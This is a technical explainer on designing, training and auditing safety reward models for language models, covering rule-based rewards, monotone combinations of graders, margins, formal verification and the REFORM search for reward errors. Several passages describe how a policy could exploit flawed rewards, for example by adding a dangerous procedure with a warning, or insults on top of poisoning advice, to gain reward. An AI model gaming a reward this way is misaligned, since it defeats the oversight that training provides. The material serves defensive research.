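The hard gate did worse than ignoring the dependencies altogether, probably because one grading error on a parent removes all the credit for its children. The graph's structure also matters, since randomly rearranging its arrows lowered GEAR's score on the medical benchmark from 62.9 to 55.8, just below the plain sum's 56.7. Writing the conditions into the text of each criterion and keeping the plain sum is simpler and achieved about half of GEAR's gain, raising the average for the two models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR.

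GEAR also removes some credit that a response deserves. When the grader scored both parent and child at 0.5 or more, the child kept only 27% of its score on average. A child with only one parent, which itself had no parents, would have kept at least half, so other criteria further up the graph must often have failed. In human-labelled cases, valid criteria kept 65% of their score, compared with 23% under the hard gate. Of 180 arrows inspected in the graphs, 91.7% were judged valid, but nobody measured how many arrows were missing.

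Lv and colleagues call their method monotone because a failed parent can only reduce a child's score, but the total reward can still rise when a response becomes more harmful. Suppose "describes a dangerous procedure" has a weight of −1, and "includes a safety warning", which applies only if the first holds, has a weight of 2. If the grader gives the warning 0.9, adding the dangerous procedure changes the weighted total from 0 to $-1+1.8=0.8$, so the policy gains by describing something dangerous and warning about it. In a plain sum with the same scores, adding the procedure would have lowered the total by 1. If the children have no children of their own, preventing this requires the penalty on the harmful criterion to be at least the sum of $(1-\lambda)w$ over the positively weighted children, where $w$ is each child's weight.

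The researchers list non-monotonic relations among those their method doesn't cover. A rubric can still express STAIR's reversal by splitting helpfulness into two criteria. Let $u$ be the probability that the response is unsafe and $d$ the score for a detailed answer. Give "unsafe" a weight of −1, "detailed" a weight of 1 that applies only if the response is safe, and a second copy of "detailed" a weight of −1 that applies only if it is unsafe. The total is

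$$-u + (1-u)d - ud = d(1-2u) - u$$

With $S=1-2u$ and $H=2d-1$, this equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(S(H+2)-1\big)$, which ranks responses exactly as STAIR's reward does.

### Choosing a form

The builder should choose a formula based on the signs of the effects. To set these, the builder divides the responses into regions, such as safe and unsafe, and writes down whether more helpfulness should raise the reward, lower it or leave it unchanged in each region, then does the same for safety. The builder also decides whether every safe response must outrank every unsafe one, and whether a small change in a grade may cause a jump in the reward. The simplest formula that fits these decisions is usually one of these.

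| Effect of helpfulness on unsafe responses | Must safe responses always come first? | Simplest form |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the reward | No | Weighted sum |
| Fades to nothing as safety falls to zero | No | Product of scores from 0 to 1 |
| None | Yes, and a jump is acceptable | Hard veto on the total |
| Lowers the reward | Yes, without a jump | $S(H+2)$ |
| Lowers it, by an unknown amount | Yes, without a jump | Lattice with the inequalities above |

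For the barking dog, a useful answer might suggest talking to the neighbour or buying earplugs, and an unsafe one might explain how to poison the dog. If the helpfulness grader gives credit for precise doses, a higher helpfulness score should lower the reward of an unsafe response, so a weighted sum or a product gives helpfulness the wrong sign. If the grader rates only the legitimate advice, $S(H+2)$ would be wrong instead, because suggesting earplugs in an unsafe answer would lower its reward.

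The safety grader's scale also matters. If the grader outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", the sum $3S+H$, the veto and STAIR's formula all rank safe responses first, and their scores all jump when the grade changes. They differ mainly in how they rank unsafe responses. Of two unsafe responses, the sum ranks the more helpful one higher, the veto scores them equally, and STAIR's formula ranks the less helpful one higher.

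## Teaching the order through ranked examples

The formulas in the previous section need grades for every response, and a builder has to choose the formulas' shape. Another approach is to collect pairs of responses whose correct order is known and train the reward to put them in that order. Two systems for language models do this: OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, and a reward model that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Meta published in 2026. Both treat the order as a soft constraint.

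### From rules to ranked responses

Rule-based rewards start from the yes-or-no statements described earlier, which Mu and colleagues call propositions. Rules then combine the propositions into tiers, which depend on the type of request. This is a simplified version:

| Tier | Request to refuse | Request to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Refuses without judging the user | Answers fully and accurately |
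| Less good | Refuses but judges the user | Answers, but not helpfully |
| Unacceptable | Complies | Does not answer |

The full system has five tiers, with separate ones for illogical responses and for disallowed content.

The grader reports probabilities, so a response has some probability of belonging to each tier. Suppose the grader is 90% sure that a response refuses, 20% sure that it judges the user and 5% sure that it complies. Multiplying the relevant probabilities gives $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.684$ for "ideal", 0.171 for "less good" and 0.05 for "unacceptable". These become 0.756, 0.189 and 0.055 when rescaled to add up to 1. The reward uses these rescaled values as features alongside the propositions. It is linear in its features, but the products let it account for interactions between propositions.

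The tiers also determine which training examples to write. For a request that the policy should refuse, Mu and colleagues prompted a language model trained only for helpfulness to write four responses: a perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen flaws, and one response with the disallowed content. Automatic filters checked for the intended traits, and the model generated a replacement for any response that lacked them. If the two flawed refusals are in the same tier, one prompt yields five ordered pairs without manual ranking. About 6,700 prompts produced nearly 27,000 responses.

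The graders that supply the features were also among the filters. If they miss a harm, it can end up in a response labelled "ideal", and the fitted reward will look correct on that response.

### Ordering the total reward

As noted earlier, the total reward adds a linear rule-based term to an existing reward model. Here that model had learned only from comparisons of helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y) = R_{\text{text}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

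Here $\phi_i$ are the features and $w_i$ their weights. The existing model stays fixed, and the fit adjusts only the weights. For each pair in which $y_a$ belongs to a higher tier than $y_b$, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{total}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{total}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

This is a hinge loss. It is zero once the better response leads by at least 1, and otherwise it equals the shortfall. The Bradley–Terry loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the lead grows.

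The loss orders the total reward, not the added term. Suppose a user asks how to poison a neighbour's dog, and the helpfulness model gives the instructions the higher score.

| Response | Existing reward | Term ordered alone | Total | Term fitted to total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Judgemental refusal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Poisoning instructions | 4 | 0 | 4 | −5 | −1 |

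The term in the third column ranks the three responses correctly by itself, but when it is added to the existing reward, the instructions still rank first. The term fitted to the total subtracts 5 from the instructions, which puts them 1 point below the judgemental refusal. It gives both refusals the same value because the existing reward already separates them by 1.

Fitting the total reward keeps the correction small, which is a stated aim of OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*. The added term should enforce the safety preferences without changing the final reward more than necessary, so that the original reward model can still score qualities such as writing style. The drawback is that the weights suit only one reward model, so anyone who replaces it has to fit them again, although this takes only a few minutes on a laptop.

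The same weights also have to work for many prompts. If the existing reward gave another set of poisoning instructions 7 instead of 4, subtracting 5 would leave 2, which is above the polite refusal's total. Mu and colleagues' procedure doesn't constrain the signs of the weights or limit the text term, so this could happen on a new prompt.

Larger weights leave more room for such cases but cost helpfulness. Mu and colleagues tried weights set by hand, evenly spaced from 1 for the ideal tier to −1 for disallowed content, and then multiplied them by ten. With the larger version, 98.6% of a medium-sized policy's responses were free of disallowed content, but it answered only 87.7% of safe requests. The fitted weights gave 94.5% and 93.7%. (The appendix table appears to have these two column headings swapped; the figures here follow its accompanying text.)

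### Results and later developments

Mu and colleagues compared three policies about the size of GPT-4. One had only helpfulness training, one also had safety comparisons from human annotators, and one used rule-based rewards. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which policy had written each one.

| Training | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
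| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, rather than of precision and recall as usual, so a policy scores well only if it avoids both harmful answers and needless refusals. If the errors are independent, the lead of 5.4 points over human safety data is nearly four standard errors, and the lead of 1.3 points over helpfulness training is little more than one.

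The measure also gives the two kinds of failure similar weight. The policy trained on human data produced no disallowed content in this test, so someone who considers a harmful answer much worse than a refusal might prefer it. It still refused at this rate after the researchers added a refusal as a bad example for every safe request, which corrected the imbalance described earlier.

Most of the prompts in that evaluation were harmless, which makes the helpfulness-only policy look safer than it is. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, a separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, rated 85.7% of the helpfulness-only policy's responses safe, compared with 95.2% for rule-based rewards and 98.8% for human safety data. The rule-based rewards made a clearer difference on these prompts, though the human data still produced the safest policy.

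Imitation also contributed to these gains, because the policy was trained to imitate the synthetic responses in the ideal tier. In tests on a smaller policy, imitation without the rule-based term improved safety moderately, and using the term without imitation made the policy refuse more safe requests. Adding the term to the overcautious reward model trained on human data reduced such refusals by 16 percentage points, so the method can correct an existing reward that is too cautious or too permissive.

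OpenAI reported using rule-based rewards from the launch of GPT-4 onwards, including for GPT-4o mini. It later trained GPT-5 with the safe-completions reward that Yuan and colleagues describe. Elsewhere, rubrics have extended the use of propositions. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) says that rubric criteria may describe several levels of performance, but warns that ambiguous wording affects training. A clear order between levels is therefore of little use if graders can't tell them apart.

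### One response under two policies

The Configurable Safety Reward Model, by Jiang and colleagues, learns an order without separate graders. It is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B that reads a written safety policy along with the conversation. Its score is the log-odds of the answer "safe":

$$r(x,y,g) = \log\frac{P(\text{safe} \mid x,y,g)}{P(\text{unsafe} \mid x,y,g)}$$

where $g$ is the policy. Most of its ranked examples compare one response under two policies. A response should look no safer under a strict policy than under a lenient one. If the lenient policy forbids only advice on killing animals and the strict one also forbids insults, a response that insults the neighbour is acceptable under the first and a violation under the second.

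The policies come from the severity-ranked guidelines described earlier. If a conversation known to be unsafe fits none of the ranked kinds of violation, a language model proposes a new kind. The conversations come from existing data sets, so only the guidelines are synthetic. Jiang and colleagues call this strictness or severity augmentation. It produced about 198,000 training pairs after the statistical filter, and they added 83,000 from Safe-RLHF, a public data set that compares two responses to the same prompt.

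The training loss for a pair of policies is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y,g_{\text{lenient}}) - r(x,y,g_{\text{strict}}) - m\big)$$

where $m$ is a margin, zero in the main experiments. Jiang and colleagues print the two rewards in the opposite order, which would make responses look safer under stricter policies. Their description and results fit the version above.

A second loss trains the model to label each response as safe or unsafe. The pairs alone can't do this, because they determine only differences between scores. A drop of 2 between policies could be from 5 to 3, which is safe under both, or from 1 to −1, which changes the label from safe to unsafe. For this task the researchers also invented rules for individual conversations, some that the response breaks and some that it doesn't, so that the correct label changes with the policy.

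The table shows how often each model put a pair in the right order. The first and last columns cover pairs of policies, and the middle one covers pairs of responses.

| Model | BeaverTails pairs | Safe-RLHF | WildGuardMix pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 65.1% | 59.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, not fine-tuned | 60.5% | 64.2% | 59.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 64.0% | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| New model, neither augmentation | 58.3% | 66.1% | 57.4% |
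| New model, severity augmentation only | 76.2% | 76.6% | 65.7% |
| New model, both augmentations | 78.2% | 76.3% | 64.8% |

Severity augmentation accounts for nearly all of the improvement. It raises accuracy by 8 to 18 percentage points, and adding the invented rules then changes accuracy by no more than 2 points. The results don't include the invented rules alone, so their separate effect on ordering is unknown.

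Jiang and colleagues caution that their test pairs of policies come from the same procedure as the training pairs. They present the results as a check that the model learned the intended order and don't claim that it would recognise severity in pairs made differently. The Safe-RLHF result is better evidence for a reward model that must compare responses, since that procedure did not create the Safe-RLHF pairs, although the model had trained on other pairs from Safe-RLHF.

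Even on familiar kinds of pairs, the full model gets more than a fifth wrong. Some of these apparent mistakes may be due to mislabeled test pairs. In the manual inspection mentioned earlier, 15% of the guideline pairs did not have the intended order. If the test pairs are similar, a perfect model would score only about 85%.

Other results show that habits from training can persist when the policy changes. The model flagged 84% of responses that violated a given category. It still flagged about 72% after the researchers deleted that category from the policy, and the rate fell to about 14% only when the category was explicitly permitted.

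### Margins

A pair records which response is better but not by how much. A margin adds this information by asking for a larger gap when the difference is larger:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m(y_c,y_r)\big)$$

For harm, $m$ could be the difference in severity level. If the current reward gap is 1, the loss is 0.31 with no margin and 2.13 with a margin of 3, so the margin makes training push the two rewards apart much harder. The margin is still a soft target, because the fitted gap can end up smaller than 3. The 1 in the hinge loss for rule-based rewards is also a margin. When that loss is zero, each tier scores at least 1 above the next, so an ideal refusal scores at least 2 above disallowed content.

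Margins became known through *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models, which based the margin on whether annotators called a response significantly, moderately or slightly better. The margin improved accuracy on clearly different pairs but also pushed scores towards two extremes. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) estimated the strength of each preference automatically and found only minor gains from a margin alone on pairs with strong preferences. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit diminished with scale.

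A margin can also require a difference between scores that should be similar. Jiang and colleagues tested margins of 0, 0.5 and 1 with a smaller model. As the margin increased, the model's F1 for labelling responses on CoSApien, a set of unfamiliar policies, fell from 0.890 to 0.842 and then 0.757. They explain that their filter establishes which guideline is stricter, but not by how much. A response that clearly violates both guidelines should get a low score under each, but a margin requires a fixed gap between those scores.

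The opposite problem is a gap that grows too large. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models*, set an upper limit $\Delta^*$ on the gap $\Delta$ between two rewards:

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta) - \log\sigma(\Delta^* - \Delta)$$

The loss is lowest at $\Delta = \Delta^*/2$, so training pulls every gap towards half the limit. The limit depends on how similar the two responses are. When similarity is measured by length, the best settings tested give a target gap of about 2.5 for two responses of equal length and about 7.5 when one is half as long as the other.

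On dialogue data, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 55.9% with limits based on length and to 56.5% with limits based on similarity of meaning. Random limits lowered it to 54.1%. The gains are small, and textual similarity would be a poor guide to harm. Adding one sentence with the dose of a poison barely changes a response's length or subject, so the method would set a small target gap where a large one is needed. A builder could keep the loss but set $\Delta^*$ from severity. With $\Delta^* = 2d$, where $d$ is the difference in severity levels, the target gap is $d$.

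*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinal regression, which predicts ordered categories, to learn from the data how much reward one level is worth, so nobody has to set it by hand. The model separates the labels with thresholds on the gap between two rewards. If the positive thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 and the negative ones mirror them, a gap of 2 has a 35% probability of being labeled "better", 27% "significantly better" and 20% "slightly better". Training fits the thresholds and the rewards together.

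They compared this method with three that use hand-set values, across two training sets, three language models and two benchmarks. The version with mirrored thresholds had the highest overall accuracy in 7 of the 12 comparisons. It beat the ordinary margin in 9 and lost to it in 2. It also predicted the strength of a preference to within one level in 72.5% of test cases, compared with 48.7% for a margin model with thresholds added afterwards. Its wrong gaps were 87% smaller than those of the Bradley–Terry model. Some of that difference may come from a change of scale, because the method penalizes large thresholds and so tends to keep all the rewards small.

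The thresholds describe how strongly annotators prefer a response, for any reason. To learn the size of a severity step, a builder would need pairs that differ only in severity, labelled with the difference in level.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) assigns quality levels to individual responses. Its model gives each response a probability distribution over a fixed scale of ratings, and labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" train it to concentrate the probability in the matching part of the scale. The same method could confine severe harm to the lowest part, whatever the prompt. The labels raised average accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.0 points on three benchmarks, so their main benefit is probably the common scale.

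### Correct on every training pair and still wrong

Suppose the training pairs contain harmless responses, responses with one mild element and responses with one severe element, all with $h = 6$. A flexible model could learn

$$R = h - 2m - 4s + 5ms$$

| Response | Reward | In the training pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 6 | Yes |
| One mild element | 4 | Yes |
| One severe element | 2 | Yes |
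| One of each | 5 | No |

Every training pair is in the right order with a gap of at least 2, so the hinge loss is zero and produces no further updates. The scores also satisfy margins of 1 for each level of severity. But the response with both kinds of harm scores higher than those with only one. If a policy has already advised poisoning the dog, it can gain 3 points of reward by also insulting the neighbour.

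A test set made the same way as the training set would not reveal the fault. Adding pairs with both kinds of harm would fix this case, and searching for failures after training can find others. But ten kinds of flaw have 1,024 combinations, even before any variation in wording.

An additive model fitted to the same pairs would avoid this problem. With weights of −2 and −4, it gives the last response a reward of 0. Its additive form extends the order to cases the examples don't cover, whereas a network that takes raw text as input has no such built-in structure.

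| | Ranked examples | Hard constraint on features |
|---|---|---|
| Input when scoring | Text is enough | Grader outputs |
| Where the order holds | Checked pairs, and probably similar ones | Every combination of feature values |
| Typical failure | New combinations and wordings | Harm that the grader misses |
| To change the order | New pairs and more training | New inequalities and a refit |

Ranked examples are therefore most useful for harms that nobody can measure reliably as separate features, and where running graders on every response would take too much compute. With Jiang and colleagues' model, a new policy also needs only new text, within the limits described above. Rule-based rewards use more compute because their graders score every response during training. Mu and colleagues chose this approach because they had seen a reward model lose part of the intended behaviour when it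 learned the rules from comparisons.

A builder can also combine the two approaches. Because the hinge loss is convex in the weights, the builder can fit rule-based rewards to ranked examples while requiring every harmful feature to have a weight of zero or less. If the features are only the propositions, without the tier probabilities, the added term cannot rise as a harmful feature increases. The examples determine the size of each penalty. If the builder also limits the text term, as described earlier, the total reward follows the same order for any penalty larger than the text term's range.

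## Checking a trained reward model for violations

Training with ranked examples or slope penalties can leave undetected violations, and even a model with hard constraints can contain a programming error. Some checks can prove that a small combiner has no violations, but for a reward model that takes raw text as input, the available checks only estimate how often it gets the order wrong.

### Certifying a small network

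Liu and colleagues turn the question "is there any violation?" into a search for the lowest slope anywhere in the permitted range of inputs. Suppose a two-layer ReLU network computes the penalty

$$P(x) = \sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

A unit contributes to the slope only when it is on, meaning that $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ is positive. Let $z_i$ be 1 for units that are on and 0 for the rest. The slope in feature $\ell$ is then

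$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial x_\ell} = \sum_i a_i w_{i\ell}\, z_i$$

Some combinations of on and off are impossible because all the units receive the same input. If $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the lowest and highest values of $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ over the permitted range, two inequalities rule those combinations out:

$$l_i(1-z_i) \;\le\; w_i \cdot x + b_i \;\le\; u_i z_i$$

Standard solvers can minimise the slope under these inequalities, because the task is a mixed-integer linear programme, a linear problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the minimum is zero or more, the penalty never falls as the feature rises. If the minimum is negative, the solver returns an input where the penalty does fall.

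For example, let $m$ and $s$ run from 0 to 3 and let

$$P = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(m) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(m+s-4)$$

The last unit turns on only when a response has more than four harmful elements, and the slope in $s$ is then $2-3=-1$. The penalty is 8 for two mild and two severe elements, but adding a third severe element lowers it to 7. A test set in which every response has at most four harmful elements would not reveal this violation, but the solver finds it.

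The same method can certify strong pairwise monotonicity, because the difference between the slopes in $s$ and $m$ is also a weighted sum of the $z_i$. The swap test compares two inputs instead of two slopes, so its programme needs two copies of the network.

The solver's running time can grow exponentially with the number of units. Liu and colleagues certified networks with 100 units in the first layer in under 4 seconds on a 48-core machine, but they consider an exact solution impractical with around 1,000 whole-number variables. The solver can stop early once it proves that the minimum is at least zero.

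Deeper networks are harder to check because the slope contains products of $z_i$ from different layers. Making the problem linear again requires a new variable for every path through the network, which is $20^3 = 8{,}000$ for three hidden layers of 20 units. Liu and colleagues instead divide a deep network into two-layer blocks and certify each one. If every block is non-decreasing, so is the whole network. A monotone network can contain a block that isn't monotone, so they also train every block to be monotone.

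Later verifiers compute quick bounds and divide the problem only where the bounds are too loose. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes this method, called branch and bound. Take the penalty $2s + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2.5)$ for $s$ from 0 to 3. If the two units could switch independently, the slope might be as low as $2-4=-2$, so this bound can't show that the penalty always increases. Dividing the range at $s=2$ is enough to prove it. Below 2, the last unit is off, so the slope is at least 2. Above 2, the first unit is on, so the slope is at least $2+3-4=1$.

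*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) uses such bounds to check monotonicity. For 100 people in an income data set, it varies one feature over its full range while holding the others fixed, and it verifies more cases than an earlier method. Each result covers only changes to that one feature for that one person. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) cites further advances in bound propagation, including splits on single units and extra inequalities called cutting planes.

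Another approach is to train networks that are easier to verify. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) writes a function as the difference of two non-decreasing parts. Evaluating each part at two opposite corners of a box of inputs bounds the function everywhere in the box. Such a bound could prove that no response with a severe element scores above 0, but it doesn't prove that each extra element lowers the score.

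### Checking every combination

When the features take only a few values, a program can compare all the scores. With $h$ from 0 to 10 and both harm counts from 0 to 3, there are 176 combinations. Comparing neighbouring combinations takes 424 comparisons for monotonicity and 99 for the strong condition, and the swap test takes 66. The result is as conclusive as a certificate for these inputs, and the method works for any kind of model.

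The grid should include combinations that never occur in the data, because an accuracy test cannot find a wrong order there, as in Chen and Ye's credit example.

Plotting one feature at a time is a poor way to check for violations. Liu and colleagues show a case from the COMPAS data in which a network's score moved in the right direction as each of four ordered features changed separately, but changing several of them together produced a violation.

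The number of combinations limits this method. A computer can quickly check the 2.1 million combinations of 21 yes-or-no features, but 40 features give about a trillion. If graders report probabilities, a grid check also misses the values between grid points. For a single feature, a builder can cover those values by bounding how fast the reward's slope changes. If the slope changes by at most $K$ per unit and the points are $\delta$ apart, then it is never negative between points as long as it is at least $K\delta/2$ at every point.

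### Why slopes at equal amounts are not enough

A gradient check computes slopes at many sampled inputs and flags any with the wrong sign. It takes little compute and works for large networks, but it can miss violations between the samples. For weak pairwise monotonicity, it can fail even if it covers every required point.

Chen and Ye propose to verify the weak condition by comparing the two slopes wherever the two features are equal. This is sufficient in an additive model but, as noted earlier, can miss a failure when the features interact. For example, let $u$ be the amount of severe harm and $v$ the amount of mild harm, both from 0 to 2, and let the penalty be

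$$f(u,v) = 10(u+v) + \tfrac{1}{2}(u-v)\big(1-(u-v)^2\big)$$

With $d = u-v$, the slopes are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial u} = 10 + \frac{1-3d^2}{2}, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial v} = 10 - \frac{1-3d^2}{2}$$

The first slope is never below 4.5 and the second is never below 9.5, so the penalty rises with both kinds of harm. On the line $u=v$, the slopes are 10.5 and 9.5, so severe harm counts for more there and the check passes. However, the penalty fails the swap test for larger amounts of harm.

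| Amount $c$ | Severe only, $f(c,0)$ | Mild only, $f(0,c)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.19 | 4.81 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 14.06 | 15.94 |
| 2 | 17 | 23 |

The check on the line describes only very small additions to equal amounts. For a larger addition $c$, the relevant slopes lie on either side of the line:

$$f(a+c,a) - f(a,a+c) = \int_0^c \left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial u}(a+t,a) - \frac{\partial f}{\partial v}(a,a+t)\right]dt$$

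At $a=0$ and $t=2$ these slopes are 4.5 and 15.5. A builder could compare slopes at such mirrored points, but computing both scores and comparing them is simpler. Checking the strong condition instead would catch this fault, but it would also reject penalties that satisfy only the weak condition.

### Paired texts for models that read raw text

A builder can check a reward model that reads raw text by reusing the matched pairs described earlier, in which an editor adds one severe element to a response. A pair is a violation if the model scores the edited version higher.

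An edit that makes a response more harmful always changes something else too. An added sentence makes the response longer and may make it more specific or less coherent. A reward model that favors long responses could then show a violation that has little to do with harm, and one that penalizes clumsy writing could hide a violation by lowering the score for the wrong reason. A second edit that adds a harmless sentence of the same length helps separate these effects.

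| Version of the response | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 |
| With a severe sentence added | 4.3 |
| With a harmless sentence of equal length added | 4.9 |

Here the version with the severe sentence scores 0.6 lower than the version with the harmless one, so the model does penalize harm. But adding the harmless sentence raises the score by 0.9, so the harmful version still scores 0.3 higher than the original. The pair counts as a violation because a policy would gain reward by making the harmful edit. The harmless control shows that the length bonus needs fixing.

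Before anyone counts violations, graders who can't see the reward should confirm that the edit in each pair added one severe element and left helpfulness and mild harm unchanged. Removing a severe element from a response that already had one gives a useful second set of pairs, because the harmful version is then the naturally written one.

### Letting the reward model guide the search

Editors find only the faults they think of. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that uses the reward model itself to find bad responses it scores high and good responses it scores low.

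To find a good response with a low score, REFORM starts with a language model trained to give good responses. At each step it takes the five most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and picks the one that minimises

$$r(x, y_{\le i}) - \alpha \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{\le i}$ is the response so far and $\pi$ is the language model. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the text fluent. (One version of the paper prints a plus sign, which would favour unlikely tokens.) To find a bad response with a high score, REFORM uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the reward.

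In one example, a misspelled set of instructions for stealing personal data scored 6.03. The two original responses, which were also harmful, scored 3.38 and 2.84. In another, a long and clumsy refusal to suggest a shampoo prank scored −3.56, while a response suggesting an ingredient that might cause an allergic reaction scored 0.73.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on 512 examples from each of two preference data sets. Random changes and prompts about named attributes found bad responses with high scores but largely missed good responses with low scores, which REFORM found. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 judged whether the new responses were still good or bad as intended. The printed formula for the success rate counts every reversed score, even if the response itself changed from good to bad or from bad to good, so it may overstate the rate of true errors.

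REFORM also repairs the model. It generates failures for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, adds them to the data with the correct labels and trains a new reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang report that robustness to added length, capitals, repetition and misspellings rose by 35–45% on average, although robustness to capitals got slightly worse. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell a little.

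| Share of ordinary pairs in the right order | Original | Retrained on all data | Fine-tuned on failures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 63.3% | 62.7% | – |
| PKU BeaverTails | 68.8% | 67.0% | 51.5% |

The losses from full retraining amount to about three and nine test pairs. Fine-tuning on the failures alone brought the model close to chance, so anyone training a model to fix violations should keep the original data in the training set.

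REFORM preserves whether a response is good or bad overall but doesn't control individual features. To test an ordering constraint on severity, a builder could start with a harmless response and search for high-scoring versions with one severe element added. Graders would then have to confirm that the other features had not changed.

### How many pairs an audit needs

Suppose an audit of $n$ independent pairs finds no violations. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. To rule out rates of 1% or more with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5% when $p = 0.01$:

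$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

A sample of 299 pairs is enough if it contains no violations. One violation raises the requirement to 473 pairs, and two raise it to 628. Bounding the violation rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 pairs with no violations.

When an audit finds violations, the report should give how many it found, the number of pairs tested and an interval for the violation rate. For example, six violations in 500 pairs is a rate of 1.2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 2.6%. The report should also list ties separately, since the constraint allows them, and give the size of the largest violations. Separate rates for each kind of harm are useful because violations can be frequent in one category even when the overall rate is low.

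The pairs also have to be independent. If 300 pairs come from 30 prompts with ten similar edits each, the audit may contain little more information than 30 pairs. Finding no violations in 30 pairs only bounds the violation rate below 9.5%.

Even a well-run audit is weak evidence about the responses an optimiser will find, because the audit's bound applies to the kind of pairs the editors wrote, whereas an optimiser selects for high scores. Suppose 1 in 1,000 responses contains a severe element that the model wrongly rewards. If the audit pairs fail at the same rate, the model has a 74% chance of passing an audit of 300 pairs. But a developer who draws 1,000 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 63% chance of drawing at least one of these responses, and the error makes such a response more likely to be kept.

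A builder should therefore also audit the winners of such selections and the output of a search like REFORM, and report their failure rates separately, along with the number of candidates searched. A search that finds failures for 40% of prompts doesn't show that 40% of ordinary responses are ranked in the wrong order. If it finds none, the model may still have failures that the search missed.

### Whether an added comparison raises the preferred response

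*On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* studies monotonicity in its other sense, which is whether adding the comparison "$y$ is better than $z$" to the training data and retraining the model increases $y$'s reward relative to $z$'s.

It does if training finds the best parameters both times. Let $L(\theta)$ be the old loss for parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell(\Delta)$ be the loss on the new comparison, which falls as the gap $\Delta = r(y) - r(z)$ grows. If $\theta_0$ minimises the old loss and $\theta_1$ minimises the new total, then

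$$L(\theta_0) \le L(\theta_1), \qquad L(\theta_1) + \ell(\Delta_1) \le L(\theta_0) + \ell(\Delta_0)$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $\ell(\Delta_1) \le \ell(\Delta_0)$, so the gap cannot have shrunk. The argument also holds for models with hard order constraints, provided both fits obey the same constraints.

Nobody can promise that training a large network finds the best parameters. The paper therefore proves a local result. It starts from a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, and adds the comparison with a small weight $\varepsilon$. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the gap then grows by approximately

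$$\varepsilon\,\sigma(-\Delta)\; g^{\top} H^{-1} g$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the gap with respect to the parameters and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This is positive unless $g$ is zero. For convex problems with suitable regularisation, such as linear rewards with a penalty on large weights, the paper proves the result for any number of added comparisons.

These theorems don't cover the hinge loss used for rule-based rewards. That loss is already zero for a pair with a gap of 3, so retraining could reduce the gap to 1 without increasing the loss. Even if the gap grows, the order may stay wrong, as when the gap rises from −1 to −0.9.

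Training on a comparison that favors $y$ can lower the score of $y$ itself. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a linear model, which the following example adapts to harm. The reward is $\beta s$, where $s$ is the number of severe elements, and a term $\beta^2/2$ in the loss discourages large weights. Without any data, $\beta = 0$. An annotator then prefers $y$, which has one severe element, to $z$, which has two. The loss is now lowest where $\beta = -\sigma(\beta)$, at about −0.40, so the score of $y$ falls from 0 to about −0.40.

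| Response | Severe elements | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $y$ | 1 | 0 | −0.40 |
| $z$ | 2 | 0 | −0.80 |

The gap between $y$ and $z$ grew as guaranteed, but $y$ now scores below $c$, although nobody compared the two. Fageot and colleagues regard this as a fault, because people may stop reporting their true preferences if honest reports lower the score of something they favoured. For a harm feature, though, a builder would want this result. A preference for a response with one severe element over a response with two suggests that severe elements are bad, so a harmless response should score higher than either.

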